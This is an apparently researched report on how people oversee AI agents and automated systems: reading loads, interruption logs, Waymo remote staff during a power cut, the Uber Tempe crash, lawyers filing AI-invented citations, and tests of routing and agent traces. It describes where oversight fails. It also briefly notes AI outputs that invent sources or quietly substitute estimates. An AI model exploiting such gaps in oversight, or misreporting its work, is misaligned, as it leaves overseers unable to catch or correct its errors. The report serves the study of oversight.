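Waiting matters when an urgent job is stuck behind trivial ones. Hochstein quotes an engineer who complained that agents make every request with equal concern, so a juice box that needs opening sounds as serious as a bleeding finger. The employee then has to read every request to decide which to answer first, which also takes attention.

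Taking people out does not keep the model busy either. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which one agent approved other agents' plans and merged their work as they built 11 features of a phone app. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest went to tests, builds, checks on a simulated phone, other commands and idle time. After a few changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features. Wilmers and colleagues count the use of tools as work, so the two percentages aren't comparable. Still, a firm that wants faster agents should check how much of the delay comes from its test software before attributing it to staff.

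### More text than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. They assumed 0.75 words per token, the unit in which models produce text, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Non-technical staff would need half their working week to read their agents' output, which is about 300,000 words. Hochstein gives the figures for individual departments.

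| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Nobody needs to read all of this, because agents write notes to themselves and several versions of the same draft, and tests can check some of the code. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed, and checking takes longer. An accountant can read a line about vehicle costs in a second but may need ten minutes to trace it back to the invoices.

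The estimate is more useful as an upper limit on how much people could have read. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of the output. Whether supervision works then depends on how well people, or the software they rely on, choose what to read.

### Work on managing agents

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what agents are doing. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese report on the study, says meta-work rose from about 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%.

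These figures come from an automatic classifier that read a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. It counted a chat as meta-work if the employee was writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, or documenting how to work with them. One-line summaries can leave out a lot. The figures also measure the share of chats rather than hours, so a two-minute chat about a dashboard counts as much as an afternoon spent on a contract.

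It is also unclear whether the increase is bad. An employee who spends an hour writing down how the company formats its contracts may save an hour of corrections every week. But if the instructions go out of date with each new model, the employee will have to keep rewriting them. To find out which is happening, the researchers would have to track whether agents need less help once the instructions exist.

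People also have to divide their attention between managing agents and attending meetings. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The company's rapid growth explains part of that increase, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Wilmers and colleagues suspect that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which they have to discuss with each other.

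### Rising output

Output per person rose while agents waited. Engineers made about five times as many commits in mid-2026 as in December 2025. Lawyers processed more contracts, and sales staff closed more deals. Some of this increase would probably have happened without AI, because the company's revenue was growing fast and it had more business to handle.

Wilmers and colleagues therefore compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. They followed the same people over time, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month, and found that output rose after adoption. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes two of the report's own cautions, that more code isn't necessarily better code and that "tool adoption is not random." As on GitHub, some engineers may have adopted agents just as a busy project began.

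Output can rise even when human attention is the bottleneck, because each hour of attention can produce more. If engineers work the same hours and make five times as many commits, each commit gets about a fifth as much of their time. Agents may need less help than before, or the engineers may be checking less.

The researchers checked whether quality had suffered by comparing code written by agents with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the program. They found no difference in how much of each kind developers deleted or reverted within 90 days. This is good evidence that agents were not writing obviously worse code than their users. But the comparison can't detect a general decline in review. If engineers now read all code less carefully, their handwritten code would get worse too, and the two kinds would still look alike.

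### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses customer logs to describe in more detail how people's use of two methods of supervising Claude Code changes with experience. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can instead switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they see a problem. A turn here is the agent's work from a user's instruction until the agent stops.

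| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of oversight, and some evidence supports that view. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical context it lacked (32% of cases). Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People who approved every action may not have been supervising carefully anyway, because of approval fatigue.

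However, some of the increase in interruptions may be a side effect of automatic approval. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by rejecting it. With automatic approval, users can stop the agent only by interrupting, so they could interrupt more often while blocking fewer mistakes overall. Some interruptions also had nothing to do with mistakes. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

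Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the logs don't record whether they were watching. They may also differ from new users in ways other than experience. The figures for automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five sessions a day.

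The study also found that, on Anthropic's public interface for developers, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical, and experienced users may take on more complex tasks.

These records show that experienced users still intervene, which counts against the idea that they have stopped supervising altogether. The records don't show whether people intervene at the right moments, because the logs contain the interruptions but not the mistakes that should have led to an interruption. Researchers could find out by planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms.

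Interrupting an agent is also useful only while someone can still undo the mistake. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on the developer interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so stepping in late is reasonable for most coding work. Stepping in late would not have helped the television station in CoworkerBench, where a single email to an advertiser caused the damage.

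Agents also stop on their own initiative to ask for help. Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its reasons for asking give a rough idea of what people contribute.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
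| To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The last two rows make up almost a quarter of the stops. They concern permission more than skill, so a more capable model might still need to stop for them. Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups, and the table covers only needs that the agent detected.

### Who decides what to do

A person can direct an agent without choosing how it does the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each one as the user's or Claude's. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

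This division looks much like the one at the accounting firm. But the person who states a decision may not have come up with it. In the experiment with the farming cooperative, analysts usually adopted the option their agent argued for, and a classifier might well label such a choice as the analyst's.

The sessions also suggest who is good at this role. The classifier rated users' expertise in the task at hand, not their programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation must follow and caught the case Claude got wrong. The table compares outcomes for similar kinds of work.

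| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Success with clear evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up without any code, among sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the benefit comes from knowing the subject reasonably well, and deep expertise adds only a little more. Training as a programmer seems to matter less. Sessions that produced code showed clear evidence of success 34% of the time for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other jobs. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory makes a similar point about research, saying that Claude can put together an overview in minutes but that the overview's value depends on how well the user can evaluate it.

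Expertise and success may be linked partly because users look less expert when a session goes badly. The classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The study also measured success within the session, so a financial report could pass every test and count as a success before the client had seen it.

Experts' instructions also produce more to check. A typical instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. At 250 words a minute, the expert would need about 13 minutes to read the output and the novice less than two and a half. The expert gets more work from each instruction, but saves time only if much of the output doesn't need reading.

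### What companies and workers report

Researchers also interview people, because logs don't show why a firm arranged its work in a particular way. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs, although their firms were hiring less. They said AI often helped most when a firm redesigned jobs and workplaces to suit it.

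If they are right, a firm may gain more by changing a process than by adding a person at its weak step. The accounting firm, for example, could have everyone who talks to a client record the call where the agent will find it, rather than keep asking its accountant to correct reports. It would then rely less on the accountant's memory. But these interviews can't show how often reorganisation succeeds, because all 58 companies use Claude and firms that tried it and gave up are missing.

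Hiring fewer juniors could eventually leave firms short of people who can supervise agents. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. The number of junior hires may not have fallen, because the company tripled in size within a year. If technical hiring also tripled, it hired as many juniors as before. But Hochstein worries about what happens if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, since senior engineers start out as juniors.

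A larger survey asked workers how much time they spend looking after AI, which the researchers call "botsitting". *Botsitting* (Crick, 2026) reports that the Work AI Institute, part of the software company Glean, surveyed 6,000 people who do digital work in the United States, Britain and Australia for its 2026 Work AI Index. On average, they reported spending 6.4 hours a week, or 16% of a 40-hour week, giving AI systems context, checking their output and correcting errors.

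InternetUA's *Офісним працівникам доводиться "няньчитися" з ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the institute worked with researchers from Notre Dame, Stanford and Berkeley. It also reports that people who spent too much time on botsitting were 73% more likely to consider leaving their jobs. The botsitting may make them unhappy, or they may work at badly run firms with both poor AI tools and unhappy staff. Glean sells software that gives AI systems access to a company's information, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people waste time supplying context by hand.

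Researchers disagree about whether this time is wasted. Rebecca Hinds, an author of the survey, says that much of the lost productivity comes from work employees should never have had to do. Crick and colleagues, in a journal paper on botsitting, treat it as hidden labour that makes AI output reliable and valuable. An accountant could do both kinds of work in one day. Telling the agent for the twelfth time which accounts belong to the furniture maker is a waste, because the firm could store that information once. Deciding how cautiously to value the unsold stock is part of the accountant's job. The survey's 6.4 hours combine both kinds of work, so they can't show how much time better software would save.

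### Context and clients

There is much less evidence about work with clients. The best example in the Anthropic study comes from the company's sales department. One account manager estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of their routine work, such as drafting emails and updating customer records, according to 华尔街见闻. Another interviewee said the time saved had allowed 30% more client meetings.

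The focus mechanism could explain this, but 30% more meetings could also mean more clients, with no extra attention for any of them. Sales staff closed more deals after they adopted agents, which fits either explanation. The two percentages are individual estimates, not department averages.

In their notes on candidates for non-technical jobs, Anthropic's interviewers now mention awareness of customers more often and skill at carrying out tasks less often. For technical jobs, they put more weight on autonomy and judgment and relatively less on specialist knowledge. These changes show which abilities Anthropic thinks people will need to supply, but they don't show that the people it hires have more of those abilities.

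Studies of hours and sessions may miss the value of remembered context altogether, because using it takes so little time. If an accountant remembers the owner's phone call and tells the agent to list the vans separately, the log contains only that short instruction. A classifier would count it as one planning decision, and a survey would add a few seconds of botsitting. Yet the instruction could determine whether the client accepts the report. To measure the value of remembered context, a firm would have to compare how often clients send back reports prepared by people who know them and by equally skilled people who don't.

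### Checking the time people say they save

Workers' own estimates are often the only figures a firm has on how much AI helps. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive. Workers have to guess how long a job would have taken without AI, because they never do the same job both ways. They may also remember the draft that took two minutes better than the hour of corrections that followed, and a colleague may have made some of those corrections.

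In the survey on botsitting, people spent an average of 6.4 hours a week looking after agents. If an accountant who spends that long says an agent saves eight hours of drafting a week, but forgot to subtract the time spent looking after it, the true saving is only 1.6 hours.

Records can correct for forgetfulness, but they can also overstate the time AI saves. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) looked at one month of Claude Code transcripts from seven technical staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR could check these estimates against only 34 known times. It also warns that people usually work on tasks they specialise in, so they would have been faster without AI than the estimates assume.

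Transcripts also leave out everything people do without AI. If an agent triples the speed of half of an engineer's work and the other half stays the same, the transcripts will show a threefold gain, but the engineer will finish the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

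## Cases in which a person was on call or signed off

Case reports can show how one mistake got past everyone who might have stopped it, which logs and surveys of thousands of sessions can't. Investigators may establish where a driver was looking one second before a crash, or which lawyer assumed that a colleague had checked a citation. But because people investigate failures far more often than uneventful days, cases can't show how often an arrangement fails or whether another would do better. One case can still refute a general claim, for example that a person in the driver's seat will step in when the software fails.

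### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo's robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel and send a question to a remote worker when a situation is ambiguous. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked several self-driving companies about such workers. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied that remote staff advise Aurora's driverless trucks but can't drive them.

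Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar arrangement. Staff answer questions such as whether a car is clean or which path it should take around an obstacle, and the software can reject their advice. A typical exchange lasts seconds, and the worker then takes the next request from any car in the fleet. A separate American team handles collisions, the police and towing. The cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed alone, and they resolve the vast majority before anyone answers.

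Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per person and 34 rides per hour of staff time, or less than two minutes per ride.

The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If 70 people were still on duty, each would now cover about 64 cars. That may not be too many, because Waymo reports that its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. But the company treats the request rate as a trade secret, so outsiders can't work out how busy the staff are.

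### When a third of the city lost power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and that some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

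Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stops each. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

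Waymo's phone line for emergency services also failed to keep up. The city's emergency department called it 31 times that day, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a well-staffed service can fail this way. Suppose 70 people answer requests that take 30 seconds each, and 800 cars each send one request over an hour. Answering them takes less than a tenth of the staff's time. If all 800 requests arrive in the same minute, the staff need almost six minutes to answer them, and about 520 cars wait longer than two minutes.

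In a large fleet, requests for help with unrelated causes tend to spread out over the day, so a few people can serve many cars. A power cut can trigger requests from hundreds of cars at once. A firm that bases its staffing on an ordinary month will therefore underestimate how many people it needs on the worst evening, when late answers also do the most harm. The accounting firm would have the same problem if a change in tax law led its agent to request help with all sixty clients in one night.

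Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is not entirely clear, because a rule in the software determined when the cars requested confirmation. That rule suited a small fleet, and Waymo describes the requests as a precaution from its early deployment.

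Stopping to wait is also safer when one car does it than when hundreds do. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if no remote worker responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. In San Francisco, a car that waited at an intersection could block the next car. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

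Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars send to staff. It can now tell the whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a manager put it in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This reduces the demands on staff when they are busiest, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. The change is worthwhile if staff nearly always answered "go ahead", which only Waymo can verify from its records.

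The company also says that it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not give the city any figures. The robotaxi company Zoox, by contrast, said in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. This keeps demand within what its staff can handle, but it means fewer rides.

### A wrong answer to the right question

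Escalation can also fail when a person answers promptly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus picking up children on 12 January 2026. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote worker in Michigan, who replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

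Nobody was hurt, and five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. But the car had detected its uncertainty, stopped and requested help, as escalation requires, and the remote worker's wrong answer made the outcome worse. The investigators have not yet explained the error. Waymo wrote in its letter that it measures its remote staff on both correctness and handling time, so they may feel some pressure to be quick, though nothing shows that this worker did.

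A car that doesn't recognise a problem won't send a request for help. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from driving on freeways without a person, after three cars entered an active construction closure. Adding remote staff would help with such mistakes only if the cars requested help first.

### One person watching one car

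Uber's test cars in 2018 relied on continuous supervision by a person in the driver's seat, who had to notice problems without any prompt from the software. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

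| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving itself at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object but never classifies it as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Does not brake hard, because the crash is now unavoidable | Starts to steer |

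The software alternately classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each change it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not predict a path. It also could not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for this.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking at false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which could have interfered with their radar. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The engineers had removed or weakened several automatic safeguards because they were counting on the operator.

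According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. This operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safeguards against automation complacency as a contributing cause.

The operator had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and had little to do on most of those trips. Misconduct may therefore not fully explain the crash, although Uber banned phones and watching a show is a deliberate distraction. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving in a day, but this crash came 19 minutes after the car began driving itself, so fatigue from hours of watching can't explain the lapse.

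Uber also could have found out that its operators were not watching. Each car had a camera that filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The operator had received a performance award a few months earlier.

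About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop. A tablet made this task simple enough for the driver to take over, but doing it required the driver to look away from the road occasionally. The driver also no longer had a colleague in the car who might have noticed the phone.

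After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It added a camera system that alerted the operators and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and stopped delaying its own system's emergency braking. Nobody can tell from the case which change mattered most, but only the two braking changes would have helped if the operator still wasn't looking.

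Waymo's staff in San Francisco had 43 cars each and ran out of time when too many cars requested help at once, so hiring more people would have helped. Uber's operator in Tempe had only one car and plenty of time, but got no prompt to pay attention until it was too late. A second person might have helped there mainly by keeping the operator alert.

### Lawyers who signed for cases that did not exist

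Lawyers do not have to react within seconds when they sign a court filing, yet they have repeatedly submitted filings that cite court decisions invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* dates to June 2023, one New York lawyer researched a filing with ChatGPT and another signed it. The first lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and accepted its answer that they were. The second trusted the first, a colleague of many years, and did not look them up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

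Two law firms made a similar mistake in *Lacey v. State Farm* in 2025. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at the other, who turned it into a brief without knowing where the research came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong in some way. A court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him. In March 2026, a US appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over filings with more than two dozen false citations or misstatements.

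At three minutes per citation, someone could have looked up all 27 in less than an hour and a half, so lack of time is a poor explanation for these failures. Finding out whether a case exists takes little skill, and the signing lawyer already had a duty to check. But each lawyer had a reason to think the work was sound. The signature showed that someone was responsible, but not that anyone had read the cases, and nothing stopped the filing from going ahead if nobody had checked them.

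The number of known cases is growing fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count in Damien Charlotin's database at 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Fines have evidently not stopped the problem, but the count can't show whether lawyers have become more or less careful, because more people now use AI for legal work, courts are looking harder for invented cases, and the database includes people who represent themselves. It also leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed.

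Specialised legal tools don't remove the need to check their output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which research tools that draw on real legal documents still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a change to court rules under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist. This may change little if lawyers only add another sentence above their signature. Software can look up whether a case exists, and Charlotin offers such a checker. A person could then spend the time checking whether the case supports the argument, which is harder to automate.

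### Deloitte's refund

Errors missed at sign-off can also get past the client. In 2025, Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The published report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used an OpenAI language model.

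Deloitte's staff should have checked the references before the firm signed off on the report. The department could also have checked them before publishing the report, but a client who pays for expert work has little reason to repeat it. A second review adds little protection if the reviewers rely on the first. Deloitte said it had resolved the matter with the client but did not publicly explain why its own review had failed.

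Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney researcher who raised the alarm about the report, knew the field well enough to doubt a book it attributed to a colleague. A reader without that knowledge would have had to look up the reference. This was easy to do, but a reader could easily have skipped it because the reference looked plausible.

The department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Rudge replied that readers could not trust recommendations built on such a basis. The department may be right about the conclusions, but the references were there so that readers could check those conclusions without relying on Deloitte. An invented source also suggests that nobody checked the less visible parts of the work.

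### The duty to oversee AI in European law

Governments increasingly require a person to oversee AI in important decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of the danger of automation bias.

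Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to Wu and colleagues' conditions for meaningful oversight, but do not specify how much time a person must have for each decision. An employer could appoint a well-trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the software, then give that recruiter 600 applications to review each day.

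These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. There is therefore no record yet of how well Article 14 works.

### Does a required overseer give false assurance?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules of this kind can do harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he surveyed 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. He concluded that people largely can't do what these policies expect. The policies may make a flawed system seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Melanie Fink has since applied this argument to Article 14.

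The Tempe case fits the argument well. Uber had a trained person in the seat, and engineers who relied on that person accepted weaker automatic braking. If they had assumed that nobody was watching, they would have had to make the car safer or keep it off public roads. Green wants agencies to show that people can actually oversee an algorithm in the way proposed before they adopt it.

One reply is that someone must be answerable when a decision goes wrong. A court can fine a lawyer but not ChatGPT, and a rejected job applicant needs a person who can explain the decision and change it. On this view, an overseer has a purpose even if they catch few errors. Margondai and colleagues cite a demanding version from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which requires that an outcome be traceable to people who properly understand the system.

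The reply is a reason to hold somebody responsible, but not a reason to choose the person who watches the screen. In Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Yet Uber's managers had removed the second operator and left the videos unwatched. Holding the firm responsible would put pressure on the people who can change staffing and design, as Deloitte's refund did to a small extent. A named overseer may still be useful for appeals, if they have the time and power to reverse a decision.

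### Measuring whether oversight works

Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators set measurable standards for how well people and AI perform together, instead of requiring that a person be present. The standards would cover how many errors reviewers detect, how often people intervene, and whether they keep up their skills, as pilots must. A firm could measure detection by planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms.

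Uber would have met a rule requiring a trained operator in every test car, but probably not one requiring the car and operator together to respond in time to, for example, 99% of staged hazards on ordinary shifts. A firm could meet the second rule by training its operators, watching them more closely or improving the brakes. Regulators would not have to know in advance which works best.

Since July 2026, California has required companies with driverless cars to provide a phone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds. The rule therefore requires both a person and a measurable response time. Its value depends on when regulators measure that time, because a company could meet the limit on every ordinary day and miss it during a power cut.

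Error-detection standards are harder to enforce. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. A small firm might need months to plant enough errors for a more precise figure. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers may be more careful if they know they are being tested. A target for how often people intervene is even easier to meet without improving anything, because a reviewer can overrule harmless decisions.

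Detection rates are also useful only where there is a right answer. A regulator could count how many invented court cases a law firm catches, but could not use such a count to measure how well people choose between defensible options, as the farming cooperative's analysts had to.

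## Tests of ways to save or sharpen human attention

A firm whose reviewers miss too many errors can hire more reviewers or make better use of those it has. Most remedies that researchers and firms have tried either give reviewers less to check or help them check better.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Selective routing sends people the items that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were. The rest get a lighter check or none. Sweden's mammography trial did this by giving only the riskiest scans a second reader.

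Suppose an agent matches 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong. An accountant has time to check 200 matches, picks the ones the agent is least confident about, and corrects every error among them. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, those 200 contain about 10 errors, and about 40 go uncorrected. If low confidence is a good enough sign of error that the 200 contain 45 errors, only 5 go uncorrected.

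To set a cut-off by cost, the firm needs calibrated probabilities from the agent as well as a good ranking. If the agent is calibrated, about 90% of the matches it rates as 90% likely to be right are right. If a check costs $10 and an uncorrected error costs $200, checking saves money on average whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. An agent that puts this chance at 2% when it is 10% will let through invoices that should be checked. Training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the probabilities the model gave its answers matched its accuracy closely before the last stage of training, and much less closely afterwards.

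In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues tested software that learned from past cases when to rely on a medical AI and when to defer to a doctor. On British breast-screening records, it would have cut false alarms by 25% and doctors' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. But the test used opinions that doctors had already recorded, and doctors who received only the difficult cases might take longer over each one or judge them differently.

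Routing also fails when the AI is confidently wrong, as the furniture agent is about the vans. People can look for such errors by checking a random sample of the confident cases, but a small sample can easily miss them. If 1% of those cases are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no errors.

### A first pass by another AI

A second AI can check the work before a person does. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested a model trained to criticise code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

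A second or third AI reviewer adds much less if all of them miss the same errors. Suppose 100 drafts each contain one error and each AI reviewer finds 80 of the errors. In the middle column of the table, the reviewers miss errors independently. In the last column, every reviewer misses the same 15 errors, perhaps because the necessary fact is not in the files, and finds 80 of the other 85.

| Who checks | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if the AIs share a blind spot |
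|---|---|---|
| One AI reviewer | 20 | 20 |
| Two AI reviewers | 4 | 15.3 |
| Three AI reviewers | 0.8 | 15.0 |
| One AI reviewer, then a person who finds half of what is left | 10 | 10 |

The person in the last row is a much worse checker than the AI, but a better second reviewer than another AI if the AIs miss the same errors. For example, an accountant who remembers the owner's phone call can find an error that AI reviewers would miss, however many of them checked.

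Using a model from another developer may help less than a firm hopes. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* adds that more reviewing agents cannot remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. The steady revert rate at the company where automated review spread quickly is compatible with this, because people tend to revert changes whose faults are easy to see.

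### Showing people what the agent did

Agents usually produce a trace, a record of their steps and stated reasons. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check an agent's work from its trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and lists its actions with explanations and screenshots.

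In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could correct it along the way. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Many participants found the traces long and repetitive.

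The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants saw a finished answer and had to judge whether it was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers judged properly | All answers judged properly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links to the evidence | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

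Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests why the flowchart did badly. A flowchart can show that an agent visited sensible pages in a sensible order without showing that it misread one of them.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

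| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

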